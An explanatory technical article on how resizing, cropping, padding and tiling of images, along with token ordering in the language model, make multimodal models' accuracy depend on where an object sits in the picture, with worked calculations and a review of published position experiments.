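# How image preprocessing causes location-dependent errors in multimodal models

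## From image file to token sequence

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns the pixels into a grid of feature vectors, which the language model processes as tokens alongside the words of the user's question. Many vision encoders accept only square images of one small size. Photographs, screenshots and scanned pages rarely have that size or shape, so ordinary image-processing software first resizes them, and may also crop them, pad them or cut them into pieces. This software can change an object differently depending on where it is in the image, and the model's accuracy then depends on location too.

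In a hypothetical example, a photograph is 2,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, and a person stands near its left end, between pixel columns 100 and 300. The software scales the photograph down to 672 by 336 pixels and keeps only the middle square, which corresponds to columns 500 to 1,500 of the original. When a user asks whether there is anyone in the picture, the model says no, which is wrong for the photograph even though it is correct for the cropped square. Improving the language model would not help, because the person's pixels never reached the encoder.

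On Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, the user enhaoz reported in *image processing is different from the github version* that two releases of the open model LLaVA-1.5 gave different answers because they prepared images differently. One seemed to crop images to a square, while the other padded them to a square with blank pixels. The *LLaVA* README describes padding as a training option that replaces cropping and "slightly reduces hallucination" (answers that the image does not support), but gives no figure for the reduction.

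### Fitting the image to the encoder

The vision encoder is usually a vision transformer, which divides its input image into patches, small squares often 14 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into one token. It adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. The number of these vectors is fixed during training. CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, comes in versions for 224×224 and 336×336 pixel images. With 14-pixel patches, a 336×336 image becomes a 24×24 grid, or 576 tokens. Some other models of the same period, such as Qwen-VL, took 448×448 images.

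A user in the forum thread *Proper way to handle non-square images with CLIP?* ran into this limit when he gave a CLIP version with 16-pixel patches an image 224 pixels high and 336 wide. The program stopped with an error because the image produced 295 tokens but the model had position embeddings for only 197. Those embeddings cover a 224-pixel square, which has 14 × 14 patches plus one summary token, whereas his image had 14 × 21 patches plus the summary token. Hugging Face's *CLIP* documentation page now lists an option, off by default, that interpolates the learned position embeddings to fit a grid of a different shape.

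There are three common ways to make a rectangular image square. A centre crop resizes the shorter side to the encoder's input size and cuts off both ends of the longer side. Padding keeps the whole picture but makes it smaller inside the square. Squashing resizes both sides to that size regardless of proportions, so people in a wide photograph look narrower.

Whether an image is cropped or squashed depends on software defaults, which vary. A public copy of OpenAI's *clip-vit-large-patch14 / preprocessor_config.json*, the settings file for one CLIP version, turns the centre crop on. The guide to *image preprocessing* in OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, also gives the centre crop as the default for most CLIP models, but lists squashing for SigLIP, a later encoder of the same family. According to Keras' *clip image converter* page, that library's default may not preserve proportions.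 Knowing that a model uses CLIP is therefore not enough to tell how an image was processed. Even two programs that both crop can differ slightly. In *Image embeddings are different from the official OpenAI clip model*, a user compared the vectors that two implementations produced for one cat photograph and found a cosine similarity of 0.9971, where identical inputs should give 1. The user attributed the gap to differences in how the programs centre-crop. A gap that small will rarely change an answer, unlike the loss of a third of the picture.

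None of these three methods gets more detail into the encoder. A page of small print is unreadable at 336 pixels, whichever method makes it square. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5 in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. They noted that the open CLIP encoders stopped at 336 pixels and that interpolating the position embeddings usually required further training on a large set of image–text pairs. For a high-resolution version of their model, they instead cut the image into squares of the encoder's size, called tiles, and encoded each one independently. They also added the features of an overview image, a small version of the whole picture, to supply global context and reduce the artefacts of splitting and merging.

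Native-resolution encoding avoids cutting the image into tiles. The encoder takes the whole image in one pass, at or near its original size and proportions, and produces more tokens for a larger image. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-UHD*, pointed out that the computation needed to encode an image whole grows quadratically, and that an encoder does worse on shapes far from those it was trained on. For example, a 672-pixel square encoded whole has 2,304 patches of 14 pixels, and attention compares every patch with every other, which makes about 5.3 million pairs. Four tiles of 576 patches need about 1.3 million. Tiling saves three quarters of the comparisons (a little less once the overview image is included) by leaving out those between patches in different tiles. An encoder trained on images of many shapes and sizes can avoid the problem with unfamiliar shapes, but it still needs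 the extra computation.

### Seams, patch boundaries and the border

Each attention layer in the encoder recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mix of other tokens' vectors, and a token "attends to" the tokens in its mix. In every layer, each patch attends to all the other patches in its tile and to none in other tiles.

The 672-pixel square shows what follows from this. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, cuts such an image into four tiles of 336 pixels, as a user describes in the bug report *Batch processing expects images of same size*; the overview image makes a fifth input. Three kinds of line run through or around the picture:

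- The border is the outer edge of the whole image, at columns 0 and 672 and at rows 0 and 672.
- A seam is a line along which two tiles meet. This image has one vertical seam, at column 336, and one horizontal seam, at row 336.
- A patch boundary separates two patches inside one tile. Vertical ones lie at every other multiple of 14: columns 14, 28, 42 and so on, 46 in all.

Now put a bottle cap 14 pixels wide at columns 357 to 371, well away from the horizontal seam. A patch boundary at column 364 cuts it in half, but the two halves belong to the same tile, and every layer of the encoder can combine them. Move the cap 28 pixels to the left. It now covers columns 329 to 343, and the line that halves it is the seam at column 336. The cut through the cap is the same as before, yet no layer of the encoder brings the halves together. Only the overview image still has the cap in one piece, at half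 the size. (A shift of 28 pixels, two patches, also keeps the cap in the same position relative to the patch grid of the overview image. A shift of 14 would not, and the comparison would then mix two changes.)

Published papers use these words loosely. Liu and colleagues call their tiles "image patches", Xu and colleagues call theirs "slices", and the LLaVA-NeXT bug report calls them "crops", a word that elsewhere implies something was discarded. "Edge" is used even more loosely. Xu and colleagues use "middle edges" for regions along the sides of an image, while other authors use "edge" for seams. A claim that a model fails "at patch edges" could therefore refer to any of the three lines.

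### Into the language model

A projector converts the encoder's vectors into the form that the language model takes. In LLaVA-1.5, the projector is a small two-layer network that treats each token separately, so 576 patches give 576 image tokens, and each still corresponds to a known place in the image. Xu and colleagues instead compress the 576 tokens of each slice to 64, using a fixed set of learned query vectors that gather information from them. After this step, a token no longer represents one small square of the image.

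A language model takes a sequence, so the grid of image tokens has to be flattened. Raster order lays the rows end to end from top to bottom, with each row running from left to right. With rows and columns numbered from 0, the token in row *r* and column *c* of a 24-by-24 grid is at position 24*r* + *c*. Horizontal neighbours are then one position apart and vertical neighbours 24, while the last token of a row is next to the first token of the following row, which comes from the opposite side of the image. When the image is split into tiles, the order also depends on how the tiles are combined. Liu and colleagues merge the tiles' features into one large map before the language model receives them. Xu and colleagues keep each slice's tokens together, with a comma between slices and a line break between rows of slices, so the bottom of a left-hand slice comes before the top of the slice to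 its right.

The language model applies a causal mask, so each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In LLaVA-style models the question follows the image, so the question's tokens can attend to every image token. Within the language model, however, the top-left image token cannot attend to any other image token, while the bottom-right one can attend to all 575 others.

Most current language models also use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. RoPE splits each token's query vector (what the token looks for) and key vector (what other tokens match against) into pairs of coordinates, and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's place in the sequence. For a query at place *m* and a key at place *n*, the attention score is then

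score = Σⱼ |qⱼ| |kⱼ| cos((*m* − *n*)θⱼ + φⱼ)

where θⱼ is the fixed rotation speed of pair *j* and φⱼ is the angle between query and key before rotation. Only the distance *m* − *n* enters. If the φⱼ are all near zero, the score is highest at distance zero and tends to fall as the cosines drift out of step. This is the "long-term decay" from which *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) derives a preference for image tokens late in raster order, and the paper treats that preference as built into the mechanism rather than learned. The formula does not quite support so strong a reading. Training sets the queries and keys, and with them the φⱼ, so a model can learn to give its highest scores at some other distance.

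The size of the effect across the picture also matters. In the 24-by-24 grid, with the question directly after the image, the top-left token lies 576 places from the first word and the bottom-right token lies one place from it. Going from the top of a column to the bottom changes the distance by 552 places; going from the left end of a row to the right end changes it by 23. If distance is what hurts, the damage should run from top to bottom, and left and right should hardly differ. RoPE decay is a poor explanation for a person missing at the far left. (Some newer models give image tokens separate row and column positions, and there the sum comes out differently.)

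### Where location can enter

The chain offers six places at which accuracy can come to depend on location.

| Cause | Stage | Where the errors should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Lost pixels | Centre crop | Both ends of the longer side, with a sharp step |
| Shrunken or distorted pixels | Resizing, padding, squashing | Everywhere alike, unless small objects gather in one region |
| Object split between tiles | Tiling | Narrow bands along the seams |
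| The encoder's preference for some regions | Vision encoder | No fixed pattern; centre against border is a natural guess |
| Token order and masking | Language model | Mostly top against bottom, if distance drives it |
| Habits from training images | Encoder and language model | Wherever those images and their captions put the emphasis |

Shrinking an image reduces every part by the same factor, but the resulting errors can still appear to depend on location because object size in photographs varies with position. Distant people, for example, are small and tend to stand near the horizon, so a loss that affects small objects will look like a loss at a certain height in the frame.

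Learned habits are the hardest cause to identify. *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) placed two images side by side and found that open models tended to describe the left one first. A model that its developers had fine-tuned on Arabic, which runs from right to left, did the same, and the paper concludes that reading direction is not the main cause. The remaining explanations are the architecture and the habits of the people who annotated the training images. The Arabic result is suggestive, but fine-tuning comes late, and a model may well retain much of what it learned earlier from left-to-right text.

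Researchers usually present location errors as an accuracy map. They place an object at many positions, ask the same question each time, and colour each position by the share of correct answers. The map alone does not show which stage caused the errors, because different causes can produce the same pattern. High accuracy in the middle and low accuracy at the sides could come from a centre crop, an encoder that favours the centre, or training photographs with the subject in the middle. A crop should produce a sharp drop in accuracy, but averaging over images of mixed proportions turns it into a gentle slope, because the crop removes an eighth of the width at each end of a 4:3 photograph and more than a fifth at each end of a 16:9 one. The choice of test positions can also make the cause harder to identify. If a test puts objects at the centres of the cells in a three-by-three grid on the 672-pixel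 image above, the middle row and middle column lie exactly on the seams, and a tiling fault will look like poor accuracy in the middle of the picture.

Xu and colleagues could not inspect the internals of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, so they moved circles around an image and asked the model to count them. The average answer changed in blocks of 256 pixels. This pattern alone did not reveal its cause, so they combined it with OpenAI's public description of 512-pixel tiles and ran a second experiment with different image sizes. They still offered overlapping tiles only as the most likely explanation, and could not explain some of the results.

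Changing one stage while leaving the others alone helps separate the causes. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) altered the causal mask between several images in one prompt. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) varied the number of image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and found that errors did not grow with distance. For the person at the far left, the obvious test is to run the same photograph and question through the cropping and padding versions of LLaVA-1.5. If the model detects the person only in the padded version, the crop probably caused the error. If it answers "no" again, the result is much less informative, because padding also halves the person's width in the encoder's input, from about 67 pixels at the cropping scale to about 34, and the model may have missed someone so small.

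## What resizing, cropping and tiling remove or cut

The preprocessing rules of most open models are public, so anyone can calculate what happens to an object at a given position without running the model. Most of this section uses the example of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel photograph that goes into an encoder with a 336-pixel input. The photograph contains an object 200 pixels square near the left border, in columns 100 to 300.

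### Making the photograph square

Let *L* be the longer side of the image, *S* the shorter side and *E* the encoder's input size. A centre crop first multiplies both sides by *E*/*S*. Only *S* original pixels of the longer side then fit into the square, and the crop discards the rest:

share lost = 1 − *S*/*L*

Half of the loss falls at each end. *E* does not appear in the formula, so an encoder with twice the resolution would lose just as much of the picture, though it would receive the rest in more detail.

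Cropping removes 1 − 1080/1920, or 43.75%, of the photograph. It keeps columns 420 to 1,500, so the object in columns 100 to 300 is lost entirely, since it ends 120 pixels to the left of the crop. In an upright image, cropping removes the top and bottom instead. An A4 page loses 29% of its height, about 15% at each end, which on many pages includes the title and the footnotes.

The crop removes only part of some objects. The left edge of the 200-pixel object can be at any column from 0 to 1,720. If every position is equally likely, there is a 51% chance that the left edge lies between columns 420 and 1,300, where the crop keeps the whole object. There is a 26% chance that the crop removes the whole object and a 23% chance that it removes part of it.

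Software can also crop more than the formula implies. One code sample in the OpenCLIP preprocessing guide resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and then crops to 224. With those settings even a square image loses a sixteenth of its width at either side and a sixteenth of its height at top and bottom, 23% of its area in all. (The guide's worked example of the ordinary crop contains a slip. It has an 800×600 image shrinking to 224×168 before a crop to 224×224, but no crop can add 56 rows. The resized image should be about 299×224, and the crop then removes a quarter of it.)

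Padding multiplies both sides by *E*/*L*. Squashing multiplies the longer side by *E*/*L* and the shorter side by *E*/*S*. The same object then has these sizes in encoder pixels, width first:

| Method | Object in columns 100–300 | Same object in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Centre crop | Absent | 62 × 62 |
| Padding | 35 × 35 | 35 × 35 |
| Squashing | 35 × 62 | 35 × 62 |

With 14-pixel patches, the object is 2.5 patches wide after padding and, if it is centred, 4.4 patches wide after a centre crop. By area, the crop gives the centred object about three times as many patches, roughly 20 against 6. Because a centre crop helps with whatever it keeps, gains in the middle of the picture can hide losses at the ends when a cropping model and a padding model are compared by average accuracy.

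Padding fills 1 − *S*/*L* of the encoder's input with blank area, the same 43.75% that the crop would have removed from the photograph. For a 1:4 image, Xu and colleagues note, only a quarter of the encoder's computation goes to real content. The padding can also be mistaken for part of the picture, or the reverse. LLaVA-1.5 pads with the average colour of CLIP's training images, a grey with RGB values of 122, 116 and 104, so a photograph with a real band of that grey along its border can look exactly like a padded one when it reaches the encoder. Xu and colleagues drew coloured rectangles surrounded by this grey and asked LLaVA-1.5 for the colour of the leftmost, rightmost, top or bottom area. The model named the rectangle's colour instead of grey in 87 to 100% of cases, depending on the side and the rectangle's proportions.

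It is less clear whether the choice between grey and black margins matters much. One participant in the forum thread *Proper way to handle non-square images with CLIP?* reported better results from adding zeros after the CLIP processor had run than from adding black margins before it. The processor subtracts the average colour, so zeros added afterwards are equivalent to grey margins. He also reported that squashing worked best for his classifier, but he gave no measurements for either claim.

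All three methods change how a position in the encoder's input relates to a position in the photograph. For a wide image, with *x* counted from the left and *y* from the top of the original, a point lands at these coordinates in the encoder's square:

- Centre crop: ((*x* − (*L* − *S*)/2) · *E*/*S*, *y* · *E*/*S*)
- Padding: (*x* · *E*/*L*, (*y* + (*L* − *S*)/2) · *E*/*L*)
- Squashing: (*x* · *E*/*L*, *y* · *E*/*S*)

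Suppose a 1920×1080 photograph is cropped to its central square, and a model locates an object a quarter of the way across that square. The object is at column 690 of the photograph, but a program that treats the answer as a quarter of the full width will draw the box at column 480. If the photograph is instead padded equally above and below to make a square, its top edge lies 22% of the way down, so vertical positions need a correction and horizontal ones do not. Squashing the photograph into a square preserves positions stated as fractions of the width and height, but distorts shapes, angles and diagonal distances.

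### How the tiling rules choose a grid

Tiling avoids the crop and keeps more detail than padding, but the software has to choose the number and arrangement of tiles, which determines where the seams fall. The rules for this choice vary by model, and most contain thresholds at which a tiny change in the image moves the seams a long way.

LLaVA-NeXT works from a short list of canvases, blank rectangles whose sides are multiples of 336 pixels. MindNLP's *llava next*, the documentation page for a port of the model, lists five by default: two tiles side by side, two stacked, three side by side, three stacked, and a two-by-two square. The code then does the following:

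1. For each canvas, it finds the largest scale at which the image fits inside and counts the pixels that the resized image would have. If this exceeds the number of pixels in the original, it uses the original number, since enlarging an image adds no detail.
2. It picks the canvas with the highest count. Between canvases with equal counts, it picks the one with the least unused area.
3. It resizes the image without changing its proportions, centres it on the canvas, fills the rest with black, and cuts the canvas into 336-pixel squares.

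On the two-by-two canvas, the example photograph would measure 672 by 378 pixels, or about 254,000 pixels. On either of the wide canvases, it would measure 597 by 336, or about 201,000. The preprocessor selects the two-by-two canvas because it keeps more pixels, and adds 147 rows of black above the photograph and 147 below. The seams between tiles run through the middle of the photograph, along column 960 and row 540 in its original coordinates.

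For images about twice as wide as they are high, a small change in width can change which canvas this rule selects. An image of 1,980 by 1,000 pixels goes on the two-by-two canvas, with seams at column 990 and row 500, so an object in the centre lies on both. An image of 2,020 by 1,000 pixels goes on the canvas with three tiles side by side, which has no horizontal seam and has vertical seams near columns 512 and 1,512. The object in the centre is no longer on a seam, although the image is only 2% wider and its scale has barely changed.

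LLaVA's list of five canvases has none with a single tile, so even a tiny image gets a seam. A 300×300 picture fits all five without losing pixels. The tie goes to a two-tile canvas, and the seam runs through the middle of the picture. The seam's direction depends on whether the software reads each pair in the list as width and height, as LLaVA's own code does, or as height and width, as MindNLP documents. If both programs go through the same list in the same order, one splits the picture into top and bottom halves and the other into left and right halves.

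InternVL, another family of open models, uses larger tiles and a longer list of possible grids. InternVL (2025) gives a tile size of 448 pixels and a maximum of 36 tiles for InternVL3. The released code compares every grid of *i* columns and *j* rows up to a chosen maximum number of tiles and picks the one whose ratio *i*/*j* is closest to the image's width divided by its height. When grids have equal ratios, such as 1×1, 2×2 and 3×3, the code starts with the smallest and moves to a larger one only if the image has more than half as many pixels as that grid. It then resizes the image to fill the grid, an order of steps that the researcher Jian Hu also describes for InternVL-2.5. This adds no black padding to the image but slightly distorts its proportions.

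For square images, the area test changes the tiling abruptly. A 633-pixel square stays in one tile, but a 634-pixel square has just over half the area of the 896-pixel grid, so it is split into four tiles, with two seams crossing in the centre. At 951 pixels the grid becomes three by three, and the seams move from the middle of the image to the one-third and two-thirds lines.

LLaVA-UHD, the model that Xu and colleagues built, lets the tiles vary in shape. For an image of width *W* and height *H* and an encoder trained on images of width *W*ᵥ and height *H*ᵥ, the rule first calculates how many encoder-sized pieces the image would fill, rounded up:

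*N* = ⌈*WH* / (*W*ᵥ*H*ᵥ)⌉

It then considers every grid of *m* columns and *n* rows with *N* − 1, *N* or *N* + 1 tiles. The neighbouring numbers are there because a prime number such as 7 would otherwise allow only a single row or a single column. Each grid receives the score

score = −| log(*Wn* / *Hm*) − log(*W*ᵥ / *H*ᵥ) |

and the highest score wins. The first logarithm contains the proportions of one tile and the second those of the encoder's training images, so a score of zero means that the tiles have exactly the familiar shape. The logarithm treats a tile that is twice too wide and one that is twice too high as equally bad. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues limited *N* to 6.

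With a 336-pixel encoder, an image of 775 by 581 pixels gives *N* = 4, and the two-by-two grid has the best score. An image of 776 by 582 pixels gives *N* = 5, which also allows grids of six tiles. A grid of three columns by two rows then scores better than two-by-two (−0.12 against −0.29) because its tiles are closer to square. One more pixel in each direction therefore replaces the vertical seam in the middle of the image with two seams, near columns 259 and 517.

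*TokenPacker* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) chooses a grid by adding two terms for every grid up to a maximum of 9 or 16 tiles of 336 pixels. The first is the fraction of the grid that the resized image would fill, which keeps padding low. The second is a tenth of the overlap between the image at its original size and the grid, calculated as the area the two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. When grids have the same proportions, this second term favours the one closest to the image's original size.

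These rules give very different results for the example photograph. The last column uses the formula introduced in the next part and assumes that the 200-pixel object is equally likely to be anywhere in the photograph.

| Rule | Columns × rows | Vertical seams, in columns of the photograph | Width of the object in the tiles | Chance that a seam cuts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 2 × 2 | 960 | 70 pixels | 32% |
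| LLaVA-UHD, at most 6 tiles | 3 × 2 | 640, 1,280 | about 114 pixels | 41% |
| TokenPacker, at most 9 tiles | 4 × 2 | Three, depending on where the padding goes | 124 pixels | 50% |
| InternVL, at most 12 tiles | 4 × 2 | 480, 960, 1,440 | 187 pixels | 50% |
| InternVL, at most 36 tiles | 7 × 4 | Every 274 columns | 327 pixels | 90% |

The two InternVL rows differ only in the maximum number of tiles. Raising it from 12 to 36 allows a grid that nearly matches the photograph's proportions, which reduces distortion but increases the number of seams from four to nine. One of these seams, at column 274, now cuts the object in columns 100 to 300, which a centre crop would have deleted. A cut object in the larger grid still covers many more patches than a whole one in LLaVA-NeXT, and more cuts don't necessarily cause more errors.

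### The chance that a seam cuts an object

Suppose an image of width *W* has *n* columns of equal tiles, and an object of width *w* is equally likely to lie anywhere across it. The object's left side can be anywhere between 0 and *W* − *w*. A seam at position *s* cuts the object whenever the left side lies between *s* − *w* and *s*, a range of length *w*. There are *n* − 1 seams. As long as the object is no wider than a tile, these ranges do not overlap and none of them extends past the border, so the lengths simply add up:

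chance of a vertical cut = (*n* − 1)*w* / (*W* − *w*)

For an object exactly as wide as a tile, *w* = *W*/*n* and the formula gives 1. Anything wider, including nearly every full line of text on a tiled page, is certain to cross a seam.

The same formula applies to rows. If horizontal and vertical positions are independent, the chance that at least one seam cuts the object is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), where *p* and *q* are the chances for columns and rows. For a 90-pixel square object in an 896-pixel square image with two-by-two tiles, the chance is 90/806, or 11.2%, in each direction and 21% overall. Enlarging the same image to 1,344 pixels and using three-by-three tiles enlarges the object to 135 pixels and raises the chance to 270/1,209, or 22.3%, in each direction and 40% overall.

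Enlarging the image doesn't change the object's share of the picture, but it can double the number of seams, which raises the chance that one cuts the object. A user can cause this by accident under InternVL's rule, which splits an 896-pixel square into two-by-two tiles but splits the same picture saved at 960 pixels into three-by-three.

Half of these cuts in a given direction leave at least three quarters of the object on one side, because a seam is equally likely to pass through any part of an object it cuts. Counting only the cuts that divide the object more evenly lowers the totals from 21% to 11% for the two-by-two grid and from 40% to 21% for the three-by-three grid.

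The assumption of random placement is a bigger problem, because photographers tend to put their subject near the middle. A grid with an even number of columns has a seam exactly there, while a grid with an odd number does not. If the centre of the 90-pixel object always lies in the middle fifth of the image, both across and down, the two-by-two grid cuts it 75% of the time and the three-by-three grid never does. The three-by-three grid cuts more objects than the two-by-two when they are placed at random but far fewer when they are centred, so a comparison of tile counts depends heavily on where the objects are in the test images.

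Seams also separate objects that they do not cut. For two small objects a horizontal distance *d* apart, the chance that a vertical seam runs between them is given by the same formula with *d* in place of *w*. In the 896-pixel image with two columns, objects 300 pixels apart end up in different tiles half the time, and with three columns they always do. A row label and its value in a table, or a cup and the person reaching for it, are therefore much more likely to end up in different tiles than either is to be cut. The encoder then cannot relate the two from the tiles, so relating them depends on the language model or the overview image.

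### What the overview image can restore

The overview image has no seams, so it keeps objects whole and pairs of objects together, but at a reduced size. For the example photograph, LLaVA-NeXT's code squashes the whole picture to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder's usual centre crop then removes nothing, because the picture is already square. The 200-pixel object measures 35 by 62 pixels in the overview image, as in the earlier table for squashing, and 70 by 70 in the tiles. For this photograph, tiling doubles the object's width but adds only an eighth to its height, so the overview image is a fairly good substitute if a seam cuts the object.

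The overview image becomes a worse substitute for the tiles as the grid grows. In the 896-pixel example with a 448-pixel encoder, the object is 90 pixels wide in the tiles and 45 in the overview image, or just over three patches. In the three-by-three version, it is 135 pixels wide in the tiles but still 45 in the overview image. A larger grid also has more cuts, and there is more detail to lose at each one.

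The difference is clearest with small text. Suppose a photograph contains a price in digits 20 pixels high and 12 wide, and InternVL cuts it into four by two tiles. Each digit is about 17 pixels high and 11 wide in the tiles. InternVL's code squashes the overview image to 448 by 448 pixels, where a digit is about 8 pixels high and less than 3 wide. If a seam passes through the price, the overview image can still show where the text is and roughly how long it is, but a 3 and an 8 will look almost the same. Xu et al. and Li et al. keep the original proportions in their overview images. This prevents letters from being squeezed narrower, but the image loses some height or needs some padding.

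The overview image complicates counting. The language model receives every uncut object twice, once in a tile and once in the overview image, and receives an object on a seam three times, once whole and twice in part. During training, the model has to learn that these are views of the same object. The arithmetic doesn't show how well it learns this for objects split in two, which are much rarer in the training images than whole ones.

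### Errors to expect from each step

Since the steps change the pixels in different ways, they should also lead to different kinds of mistake.

| Step | Change to the picture | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Centre crop | Both ends of the longer side disappear | Denial that an object is there; counts that are too low; boxes in the wrong place if software maps them onto the full picture |
| Padding | Everything shrinks, and blank bands appear | Misreading of small text and denial of small objects, at any position; wrong coordinates along the shorter side |
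| Squashing | Objects become too narrow or too flat | Misreading of narrow letters; wrong judgements of shape and angle |
| Tiling | Seams cut some objects and separate others | Misreading of words on a seam; double counting of an object in two pieces; wrong relations between objects in different tiles; coordinates that refer to a tile instead of the whole picture |
| Tiling with overlap | A strip along each seam appears in both tiles | Double counting of whole objects in the strip |
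| Overview image without tiles | The whole picture is small | Misreading of detail; relations between large objects should survive |

Some entries are easier to check than others. A centre crop should change accuracy at exact columns, 420 and 1,500 in the example, so an experimenter who sees accuracy drop at column 700 can rule it out as the cause. Double counting is also fairly specific, since neither padding nor squashing duplicates any part of the image. Misreading appears in four of the six rows, so an experimenter can infer little about the cause from it without varying the position of the text while keeping its size constant.

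The percentages in this section measure how often preprocessing cuts or removes an object, not how often the model answers wrongly. A 21% chance of a cut does not mean 21% wrong answers, because the larger piece is often enough to recognise the object, the overview image shows it whole, and the language model receives the tokens of both tiles and may learn to combine them. A model can also fail on an object that reached the encoder large and in one piece. The percentages come closest to predicting failures for the centre crop, where the encoder receives no pixels of the object, but even there a model can guess correctly. If the crop removes a dog but leaves the lead in its owner's hand, the model may well answer that there is a dog in the picture.

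## Experiments that move the same object across the image

Testing a model is the only way to show whether cutting an object leads to a worse answer. Experimenters usually move one object across an otherwise plain image, because in ordinary photographs objects away from the middle also tend to be smaller or partly hidden. When only the position changes, any difference in accuracy must come from the preprocessing, the encoder or the language model.

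### Objects on a seam

*HiRes-LLaVA* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of this kind for tiled models, EntityGrid-QA, and a model whose SliceRestore adapter passes information between tiles. In the test, an object appears on a blank canvas in one of nine positions, arranged three by three. The canvas is exactly twice as wide and high as the encoder's input, so the software cuts it into four tiles without resizing or padding. The objects include printed words, numbers, simple shapes and pictures such as a teddy bear. Multiple-choice questions ask what the object is, where it is, or how many there are.

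The middle row and middle column of the nine positions lie on the seams, so five positions are on a seam and four are inside tiles. Huang and colleagues call the five seam positions "edge" and the other four "center", although the "edge" group includes the exact middle of the picture, where the two seams cross, and the "center" group consists of the four corners. Someone who skims the results could conclude that the models do badly near the border, when they do better in the corners.

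| Model | Accuracy on a seam | Accuracy inside a tile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 58.2% | 66.2% | 8 points |
| Monkey | 57.4% | 63.2% | 6 points |
| Xcomposer | 59.2% | 68.0% | 9 points |

The layout helps rule out two other explanations. Both groups of positions have the same average location, the middle of the canvas, so a steady decline from bottom to top or from left to right would affect them equally. A general preference for the middle of the canvas would favour the seam positions, but they did worse.

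Seams don't explain all of the variation in accuracy across positions. Huang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0031 for LLaVA-NeXT. That is too small to be the standard deviation over the nine positions, because the eight-point gap between seam and interior positions alone implies about 0.04. The figure is probably a variance. If so, the difference between seam and interior accounts for only about half of the variation in LLaVA-NeXT and Monkey, and about three quarters in Xcomposer. The rest is variation among the seam positions or among the corners.

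The bigger gap in the evidence is a missing control. Huang and colleagues did not run a model without tiles, such as LLaVA-1.5, on the same pictures. If such a model also did worse in the middle row and column, seams could not be the reason. (Their reference for Xcomposer is to the first InternLM-XComposer paper, from 2023, while tiling came to that family later. They describe the models they compare as slicing-based, so they presumably ran a later version. If they ran the original, its row in the table would be the missing control, and it would count against the seam explanation.)

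They also show two errors on real charts and documents. A seam ran through the number 1.14, and Monkey read it as 1.4. In the same picture, years and percentages fell in different tiles, and LLaVA-NeXT gave 2014 the percentage that belonged to 2017. One would expect both errors from tiling, but the developers of a competing model chose these examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often such errors occur.

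### Digits on a patch boundary

Every seam is also a patch boundary, so some of the loss at seams might come from the patch boundary rather than from the separation into tiles. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested patch boundaries on their own in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, using five open models that process the image without tiling it: BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and Fuyu-8B. They printed a number in small digits on a white background and moved it in small steps, first sideways across vertical patch boundaries and then vertically across horizontal ones. The number had three digits, as many as fit inside one 14-pixel patch, or six for Fuyu-8B, whose patches measure 30 pixels. Each model read 100 random numbers and earned partial credit for answers that were nearly right.

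With vertical boundaries, four of the five models read the number better when a boundary split it than when it was entirely inside one patch. The exception was Fuyu-8B, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its larger patches are the reason. Even Qwen-VL-Chat, which was close to perfect, varied by about ten points. A plausible reason for the gain is that the encoder starts with one vector per patch, so a number split across two patches is represented by two vectors instead of one.

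With horizontal boundaries, LLaVA-1.5 again did best at the boundary, but the other four models showed no such gain. Zhang and colleagues propose two reasons: a horizontal boundary cuts every digit while a vertical one cuts at most one, and the upper and lower halves are far apart in raster order.

The raster-order explanation fits the paper's own results poorly. LLaVA-1.5 was the only model that improved, even though it places the two halves of a digit 24 positions apart in the sequence. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat compress the patches into a fixed set of tokens that does not preserve the rows. Distance could still matter in Fuyu-8B, but damage to the digits' shapes better explains the other models' results.

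Splitting an object between two patches helps in one experiment, but splitting it between two tiles hurts in the other, because the encoder can combine patches from the same pass but not separate tiles. The benefit of crossing a patch boundary also depends on the object's size. A tiny number gets twice as many tokens when it covers two patches instead of one, but an object ten patches wide already has plenty and gains almost nothing from one more boundary. If a tile seam cuts that larger object, the encoder still processes its halves separately.

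Neither team measured both effects in one model. The bottle-cap comparison from the first section would do so, using the same object cut in half once by a patch boundary and once by a seam 28 pixels away. Without it, the evidence for the contrast comes from different models, objects and scoring methods, although the mechanism behind the contrast is well understood.

### Accuracy maps on square images

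Zhang and colleagues also mapped accuracy across the image. They divided it into cells of 28 by 28 pixels, each made of four patches. For Fuyu-8B, each cell was a single patch. They printed a three-digit number in the middle of one cell at a time, so the patch boundaries cut the number in the same way everywhere. The images matched the models' input sizes, so they weren't cropped, and none of these models uses tiles.

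Accuracy still varied a great deal. All the models except LLaVA-1.5 had trouble with numbers on the right, and BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP also had trouble on the left. Qwen-VL-Chat was nearly perfect in most cells, but its best and worst cells were 58 points apart. That gap compares the two extremes of a 16-by-16 grid, so a single bad cell can produce it and it doesn't show the typical loss. With 100 numbers in each cell, though, it is far too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues guess, but did not test, that the training images cause the variation, because text in them usually runs from left to right and sits near the middle, leaving few examples on the right side and at the margins.

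Fuyu-8B did much worse in the first row than anywhere else. It has no separate vision encoder, and its patches go almost directly into the language model, so neither tiling nor encoder bias can be the cause. Distance from the question is also an unlikely cause. The image was only ten patches wide, so the second row was just ten positions closer to the question than the first, and distance should have hurt both rows about equally. In the middle layers, Zhang and colleagues found strong attention to the blank patches before a number when it was in the first row, but not when it was lower down. They do not explain why.

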